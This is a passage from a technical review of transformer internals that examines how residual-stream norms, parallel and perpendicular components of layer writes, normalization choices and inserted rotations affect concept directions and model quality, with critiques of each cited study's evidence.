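The norm of a state could matter to a model without indicating which concepts a text expresses. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether the norm indicates concepts in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on four datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes on states scaled to length one did about as well as probes on the original states, while probes on the norm alone stayed near chance, so the norm carries almost no information about these concepts.

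The norm of the edited states affected text quality in Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiments. At a layer three quarters of the way through each model, they gave every state a chosen cosine with the concept direction, either by rotating the state and keeping its norm, or by adding as much of the concept direction as necessary and letting the state grow. At high cosines, the rotated states produced much worse text than the states that grew. Making the rotated states 20% longer at a cosine of 0.7 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Success on the steering tasks changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried.

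One suggested explanation is that a state of fixed length has limited capacity, so a strong concept crowds out everything else. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the next sublayer receives the same normalized copy even if the state is 20% longer. The state's balance with later writes is a better candidate. Rotating a state to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction, without changing its length, leaves its other content at only about 71% of its original length. Later layers still write vectors of roughly the usual length, which now outweigh that content. Lengthening the rotated state by 20% brings the other content back to 86%, and adding the concept direction instead of rotating leaves it at 100%.

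If this is right, perplexity should keep improving up to a factor of about 1.4, which fully restores the other content, but they tried factors only up to 1.2. They also used only one random seed and two splits of the data, and steered at only one depth per model, so the best factor could differ at other depths.

### Removing the parallel or the perpendicular part of each write

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, edited the writes and left the states to follow. If a sublayer receives the state $h$ and writes $w$, they split the write into a part along the state and a part perpendicular to it:

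$$w = \alpha h + w_\perp,\qquad \alpha = \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2},\qquad h' = (1+\alpha)\,h + w_\perp$$

The parallel part only lengthens or shortens the state, and the perpendicular part turns it. He and colleagues multiplied one part by factors from 0 to 3 or more in every layer at once, keeping the other part unchanged.

They also made the same edit inside attention, on a head's average of value vectors (the normalized states after its value matrix) before the output matrix maps that average back to the stream. Here the reference was the current token's own value vector. In the main version, they left the token's own contribution to the average alone and edited only what came from other tokens. This table gives the effect on the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B on Wikipedia text:

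| What they edited | Scaling the parallel part | Removing the perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|
| Values from other tokens | less than 1 point between factors 0 and 1, at most 1.3 up to factor 3 | tens of thousands |
| Attention write | larger effect | tens of thousands |
| MLP write | largest effect, steep outside factors 0 to 1 | millions |

Removing the perpendicular part makes the model confidently predict the wrong tokens. Its perplexity rises into the millions, whereas guessing evenly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000.

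The collapse is less surprising than it looks, because an attention sublayer that can write only along the current state can't add anything from other tokens except a change in length. Removing the perpendicular part is also a much larger edit than removing the parallel part. In Qwen3-0.6B, the perpendicular part held about 91% of the attention write's squared length, and the parallel part held about 9%. Because He and colleagues edited all layers together, the result is weak evidence about how much a model needs any single write. *Transformer Layers as Painters* reports that pretrained models still solve some kinds of problems when researchers skip middle layers or run them in a different order. Reordering would probably do more harm if each middle layer could read concepts only in the exact directions that the layer before it normally supplies.

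The stream's sensitivity to parallel edits fits the idea that the balance between old content and later writes matters. If each layer's parallel part lengthened the old state by 5%, old content would grow by a factor of about 4 over the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Tripling the parallel part would raise the growth to 15% per layer, or a factor of about 50 overall, so old content would swamp the later writes. Setting the parallel part to zero would change the balance much less, since it would only remove the factor of 4. Real parallel parts vary in size and sign, so this only illustrates why scaling them up can do more harm than removing them.

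#### The state is not the concept vector

He et al. describe writes perpendicular to the state as steering the meaning of a representation and parallel writes as adjusting its strength. Either description can be wrong for a concept direction, because they measured the parts of each write against the state rather than the concept vector. A write that is the same on all texts leaves the concept direction unchanged, even if it is perpendicular to the state and turns it.

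A layer's write that is parallel to the state can still change the concept direction if the write's size depends on the concept. Suppose the mean states are (3, 40) with the concept and (0, 40) without it, and a layer adds 10% of the state on texts with the concept and nothing on the others. The layer then adds (0.3, 4) to the first mean, which changes the concept vector from (3, 0) to (3.3, 4) and rotates it by 50 degrees. Normalization removes most of this rotation, so later sublayers would hardly respond to it, but a probe trained on the raw states at both layers would still show drift.

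The experiments show that models depend on where writes turn the state. They don't show how much of that turning is specific to a concept, or whether the concept directions turn with the state.

#### Benchmarks, training and compression

He and colleagues then removed the parallel part altogether and scored the models on seven standard benchmarks of common sense and reasoning. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, routes each token through only some of its weights. These are the average scores in percent:

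| Edit | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 73.4 |
| Parallel part of values from other tokens removed | 60.1 | 73.3 |
| Parallel part of the attention write removed | 59.2 | 70.7 |
| Parallel part of all values removed, including the token's own | 53.4 | 63.4 |
| Attention to the token's own position blocked | 39.2 | 40.7 |

(The attention-write and blocking edits had their own baseline runs, so small differences from the other rows are only approximate.)

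The damage from an edit depends on more than its size. In Qwen3-0.6B, editing the values from other tokens changed the attention write by 49% of its length, while removing the parallel part of the write changed it by 25%. Yet in the two larger Qwen models, editing the values did less damage than editing the write. Removing the token's own contribution as well lowered scores by 8 to 10 points, so a token's value vector seems to carry something later layers need.

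The parallel part of the values from other tokens matters in long texts, so it is too strong to call it redundant there, as He and colleagues do. On 13 tasks that require finding and combining information in a long context, removing it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 86.9% to 75.6% at 4,000 tokens, and from 79.3% to 62.0% at 12,000. Halving it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 and 2.4 points. Smaller models were more sensitive, and even halving it lowered Gemma-3-1B's accuracy by 5.3 points at 4,000 tokens.

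In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the parallel part of the contributions that make up the MLP write raised the loss by only 0.004 and barely changed the model's scores on most other tests. Removing the parallel part of the whole write raised the loss by 0.12, and removing the perpendicular part of the contributions raised it by more than 13.

Models can also learn without a parallel part. He and colleagues trained GPT-style models from scratch and removed the parallel part of attention throughout training and evaluation. In models of 296 to 528 million parameters, this lowered the loss on held-out text. In larger models, it raised the average score on six benchmarks:

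| Model size | Normal training | Parallel part of the attention write removed | Parallel part of all values removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 58.5 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 60.2 | 60.9 | 61.7 |

The best version was the one that lowered trained Qwen models' scores by 8 to 10 points, because it also removed the token's own contribution. The damage from editing a trained model therefore shows what its layers rely on, and a model trained without the removed component may not need it. The gains are small, and one of the six benchmarks got worse at 1.4 billion parameters, so confirming the gains would take several random seeds.

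He and colleagues also compared four ways of compressing Qwen3-4B, which either store its weights less precisely or set half of them to zero. For each layer, they split the error in the compressed model's write into parts parallel and perpendicular to the original write, rather than to the state or a concept vector. Ranking the methods by perpendicular error gave the same order as ranking them by quality, but ranking them by parallel error didn't. They take this as evidence that perpendicular errors cause the damage. But in the attention writes, the perpendicular error made up 87.5 to 98% of the total error and was almost perfectly correlated with it, so it is hardly possible to tell from these data whether the damage comes from the error's direction or its size.

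### Rotating the content that attention mixes

Attention can turn a concept by importing it in a new direction, but some directions seem to be much more costly than others. To test his argument that averaging over tokens would blur predictions written along the read-out's directions, Oskin rotated every head's value vectors towards the read-out by a small angle in his five usable models. He compared the increase in loss with that from a random rotation of the same size:

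| Rotation | Damage relative to a random rotation | Without averaging over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 64 times (38 to 82 across models) | 1.05 times |
| 20° | 84 times (71 to 107 across models) | 1.14 times |
| 40° | 16 times | |

At 40 degrees, the ratio drops because even a random rotation badly damages the model. In the last column, each position kept its own rotated value vector instead of receiving an average. Rotating the values toward the read-out then did little more damage than rotating them randomly, so the extra damage seems to come from mixing.

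That control would be stronger with more detail about the baseline. Removing the averaging is a drastic edit, since attention can then no longer bring in information from other tokens. If Oskin measured the damage against the intact model, both rotations would start from an already high loss, and the ratio of their damage would be near 1 even if mixing played no special role. The control is much more convincing if he measured the damage against the model without averaging.

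MLPs also complicate the account. An MLP doesn't mix tokens, so it can't blur them together, yet through the body of the network its writes are about as far from the read-out as attention's, at an average of 84.5 degrees compared with 84.9. Oskin proposes that attention forces the shared content away from the read-out, and that MLPs then write where the content they build on already is. The experiment tests the claim about attention but not the one about MLPs.

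The result implies that attention can't turn a concept far towards the read-out in layers where it still has to average that content over tokens. Concept directions can still turn within nearly all of the space. The comparison with random rotations also suggests that later layers tolerate a modest change in the direction in which content arrives. It is unknown how much of the turn from one layer to the next comes from mixing. Measuring this would require removing only the concept-dependent part of each attention write, then re-estimating the concept direction at the next layer.

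## What happens when training or architecture is changed

Editing a frozen model can do damage simply because the later layers never received the resulting states during training. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a new model with the change already in place.

### Architectures that control the norm

Figliolia and Millidge wanted late layers to have as much influence on the stream as early ones. Because multiplying each write by the current scale of the stream had made training unstable, their norm-agnostic architecture, NAG, also removes the part of each write that points along the state. With $\rho$ for the root mean square of the state $x$, and $\bar x = x/\rho$ for its normalized copy, the update is

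$$x' = \rho\,\bigl(\bar x + \alpha\, m\, \hat w\bigr)$$

where $\hat w$ is the perpendicular part of the sublayer's output, rescaled to the length of $\bar x$. Each sublayer has its own learned number $\alpha$. The factor $m$, between 0 and 1, depends on how well the state matches 32 learned directions. However long the state already is, its norm grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2m^2}$ and it turns by $\arctan(\alpha m)$.

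NAG models and ordinary pre-norm models with 18 to 40 layers were each trained on 50 billion tokens, with the deeper models made narrower to keep the number of parameters the same. The norm in the 18-layer NAG model was about 120 times smaller than in its ordinary counterpart. Dilution depends on how much the norm grows between two layers, not on its absolute size, so this doesn't mean dilution was 120 times smaller.

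In NAG, Figliolia and Millidge initialized $\alpha$ at $1/\sqrt{l}$ for layer $l$, so later writes started out smaller relative to the state, as they would in a stream that sums perpendicular writes of equal length. After training, the average $\alpha m$ was about the same at every depth. The total angle through which the states turned grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, whereas it levelled off in the ordinary models. NAG's late layers therefore turn the state about as much as its early ones and must dilute old content about as fast, so controlling the norm this way does not preserve what earlier layers wrote.

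NAG had a lower training loss at all five depths, with the largest gain at 40 layers. At 22 layers, the loss was 2.337, compared with 2.355 for the ordinary model. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy rose by 0.9 points at 18 layers and 1.9 points at 40, while results on other benchmarks were mixed. But NAG also fixes the length of the writes, subtracts their mean, drops the final normalization and greatly reduces how much the heads attend to the first token. He and colleagues got small gains just by training without the parallel part, so NAG's lower loss doesn't show that norm growth was the problem.

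Figliolia and Millidge also found evidence in the ordinary models for why deleting old content is hard. They grouped states that point in nearly the same direction and compared their lengths. In the 18-layer model, the 10th percentile was 28% below the group's average and the 90th was 30% above it. In the 40-layer model, the spread was about 20% either way. A layer in the 18-layer model with fixed weights tuned to the average length would subtract 38% too much of an old vector from a state at the 10th percentile and leave 23% of it in a state at the 90th. This spread is wider than the tightly clustered norms in other models had suggested, so the difficulty of cancelling old content may matter more than it seemed.

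Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, controlled the norm by shrinking the old state whenever a sublayer adds something. They built on nGPT, an earlier architecture that keeps every state at length one. If $h$ is the state and $\hat w$ the sublayer's output scaled to length one, both architectures compute

$$h' = \nu\,\bigl((1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\hat w\bigr)$$

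where $\alpha$ is again learned (in practice it has a separate value for each coordinate). In nGPT, $\nu$ is whatever number brings the result back to length one. The new version, anGPT, uses a factor that depends only on $\alpha$. Their derivation gives $\nu = 1/\sqrt{1-2\alpha+2\alpha^2}$, which is right on average if $\hat w$ is perpendicular to the state, although the paper prints the factor without the inverse square root.

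A constant norm doesn't prevent dilution. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an old vector keeps 99.4% of its length at each sublayer, which leaves 75% after 24 layers, or 48 sublayers. A pre-norm stream whose perpendicular writes are 11% as long as the state dilutes the vector by the same amount, because the norm grows while the vector's length stays fixed. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) summarizes a proof by Blake and colleagues that any pre-norm network can be rewritten as one whose stream has a constant scale, with multipliers that preserve the size of each write relative to the state. Norm control can, however, change how large those relative writes become during training.

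In an ordinary model with 500 million parameters, the norm of the residual stream grew roughly exponentially with depth. nGPT eliminated this growth and anGPT greatly reduced it. Averaged over training budgets of 5 to 70 billion tokens, anGPT converged 1.4 times as fast as the ordinary model, and nGPT 1.29 times as fast. In a smaller test, replacing nGPT's normalization after each addition with a constant factor left its performance unchanged, so exact control of the norm didn't seem to matter.

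The speed-up is hard to attribute to the norm because these models also limit the size of the weights and train without weight decay. Franke and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed. They mainly report norms and losses, which don't measure how far each layer turns the state.

### Which part of normalization matters

Everett separated the rescaling in RMSNorm's Jacobian from the projection, which removes the part of a change along the current state, and measured the effective rank of the whole network's Jacobian. This rank is roughly the number of directions in which small changes at the input can still appear at the output. If it collapses, changes that started in different directions end up in nearly the same few, and a later layer can hardly distinguish them.

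The networks were stacks of MLP blocks without attention, with 256 coordinates and random weights. Everett first varied the position of the normalization. With RMSNorm on the input or output of each block's MLP, the rank levelled off at a moderate value as depth increased. With RMSNorm on the stream after the addition, as in post-norm models, the rank collapsed as fast as it did without normalization.

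To test whether the projection causes this collapse, Everett kept the division by the state's length but treated the length as a constant when computing the Jacobian. This left the states identical to those with ordinary RMSNorm but removed the projection. The rank still collapsed. Across three scales of the initial weights, the projection accounted for a loss of at most 0.4% of the full rank.

The rescaling sets how strongly each block acts on a change in the stream relative to the skip connection, which passes the change along as it is. This relative strength stays constant in a post-norm network, where every block receives a stream of the same length, but falls with depth in a pre-norm network, where the stream's length grows roughly as the square root of depth.

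Everett's formula for the ratio can be turned into angles. With ReLU and standard initial weights, a block adds to a small change a nearly perpendicular vector 0.71 times as long when the stream has a root mean square of 1. That turns the change by 35 degrees. Each pre-norm block also raises the stream's mean square by about 0.5, so after 48 blocks the root mean square is 5 and the next block turns the change by only 8 degrees. If every added vector points in a new direction, the results are:

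| Blocks passed | Cosine with the original change, pre-norm | Cosine with the original change, post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 48 | 0.20 | less than 0.001 |

At initialization, a growing norm helps directions persist through late layers because it weakens the effect of the writes that would turn them. But as Everett points out, a block that barely turns any direction also contributes little computation. Architectures like NAG restore the influence of late layers, so there is reason to expect more drift in them.

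Everett also trained networks with different placements of the normalization on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Pre-norm networks trained successfully at every depth and initial weight scale tested. Post-norm networks had only chance accuracy where the rank at initialization had collapsed to 1 or 2% of the width. CIFAR-10 is an easy task, so these results show whether a network trains at all but are weak evidence about language models.

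The results that separate the effect of rescaling from that of projection come from networks with random weights. They also use rank as the measure, which is a poor guide to any one concept. With 256 coordinates, 0.4% of the full rank is about one direction. If a concept in a trained model lay mostly along the state vector, the projection would remove most of it from the next sublayer's input but hardly change the rank.

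None of these three papers on norms and normalization measured concept directions across layers. Figliolia and Millidge came closest, with heatmaps that compare the directions in which each NAG layer is most active. These directions are more similar for neighbouring layers than for distant ones. But each direction is a weighted average of states, without the common mean subtracted, so the pattern may only show that the average state changes direction across layers.

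### Building a rotation into the stream

Oskin did measure concept directions from layer to layer, in models with ordinary pre-norm layers. He trained new 12-layer models with one fixed rotation $R$ in the residual stream, between the first six layers and the last six:

$$h \leftarrow R\,h, \qquad R = Q^\top R_{90}\, Q$$

Here $R_{90}$ rotates each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees, and $Q$ is a random orthogonal matrix that spreads the rotation over all coordinates. Every vector turns by exactly 90 degrees, so the cosine between a concept direction before the boundary and the same direction after it is zero, which means no persistence by the strict measure.

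The rotation was not the only change. Oskin also added a penalty to the training loss that kept the first six layers' states at right angles to the final prediction, as seen through the read-out, and pushed the last six towards it. The table compares the models on perplexity and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage:

| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
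| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 |
| Penalty only | 2 of 8 | 0.161 and 0.237 | 33.0 and 20.6 |
| Penalty and dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 |
| Penalty and sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 |

The sparse rotation swaps the two coordinates in each pair and flips one sign, so the normalization gains and the weights can compensate for it almost entirely. The dense rotation is much harder to compensate for, but quality was about the same. The average LAMBADA score was 0.263 over 25 runs with 13 different rotations.

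A model can learn to work with such a rotation because the skip connection carries the rotated state. Everything the later layers receive from earlier ones has turned the same way, so they can learn weights for the new coordinates. Without retraining, the rotation is destructive. When Oskin applied it to an ordinary trained model, the final state was 83 degrees from the direction of the model's prediction. Vardhan and Teja's turn of about 29 degrees, repeated over eight layers of a frozen model, was also very damaging. The damage in frozen models therefore comes from the mismatch with the later layers, and a large turn is harmless if the model trains with it.

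Retraining also complicates the result that turning attention's value vectors by 10 degrees towards the read-out did 64 times as much damage as a random turn. Oskin trained 15 models with a penalty that pulled every layer's state towards the final prediction. Six were usable, with an average perplexity of 19.5, so a model can put all its layers near the read-out's directions and still predict almost normally. On average, the MLPs in these models added 9,103 to the predicted token's score and attention subtracted 8,113, compared with an MLP total of 255 in ordinary models. The states in the early and middle layers also varied along about 14 effective dimensions instead of 25. This fits Oskin's argument that attention can't mix content along the read-out's directions without blurring the prediction, since attention had to lower the predicted token's score to keep the prediction sharp.

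### Choosing the directions in advance

In a further experiment, Oskin drew a random orthogonal basis $B$ before training and penalized the first six layers if their states were correlated along different axes of that basis. With $\bar x$ for the normalized state that a layer receives, the penalty for one layer is

$$M = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(B^\top \bar x)(B^\top \bar x)^\top\bigr], \qquad \sum_{i\neq j} \frac{M_{ij}^2}{M_{ii}M_{jj}}$$

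Dividing by the diagonal entries matters because, with a single ratio for the whole matrix, a model can satisfy the penalty by making one direction very large. This aligns one axis and leaves the others unchanged.

Seven of eight runs succeeded. Squared correlations between axes were 3 to 28 times lower in the prescribed basis than in the comparison bases. This held at all six layers, and also after removing the five directions along which the states varied most. The LAMBADA score was 0.265, and perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. The inserted rotation and its penalty were still in place, so the model differed from an ordinary one in more than its basis.

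These results, together with the earlier finding that two ordinary models with different random seeds represent their concepts in nearly orthogonal directions, suggest that the particular directions are arbitrary. The training data and task determine what the read-out has to produce, but many arrangements of the middle layers can produce it equally well, and the random seed selects one. Oskin compares this to a choice of coordinates, which has to be made but doesn't affect the outcome. The angles between concepts within one model may not be arbitrary in this way. Murphy and Brostow could map word directions between separately trained models with a rotation, which would not work if each model arranged them at different angles.

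Differences in concept directions between seeds don't show whether turning those directions between layers is useful. A rotation shared by all layers leaves the cosines between layers unchanged, so two models can hold their concepts in unrelated directions while both depend on turning them by about 29 degrees per layer.

Oskin's own measurements support this. In the models with an inserted rotation, concept directions in the first six layers still turned by 28.7 degrees per layer, compared with 29.0 in ordinary models. Oskin attributes the turn to each layer's asymmetric response, which a fixed rotation at one boundary doesn't alter. These models therefore never had to work without the turning.

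Prescribing a basis doesn't necessarily remove the turning either. The penalty requires uncorrelated axes but doesn't assign a concept to any of them, so a concept could lie along the first axis at layer 2 and the fifth at layer 3 without increasing the penalty. Oskin doesn't report the turn per layer for these runs, so it is unclear whether sharing a basis across six layers slowed the drift. A direct test would penalize the turn itself, for example by fitting each layer's linear response during training and pushing its antisymmetric part towards zero, and then check whether the model still predicts as well.
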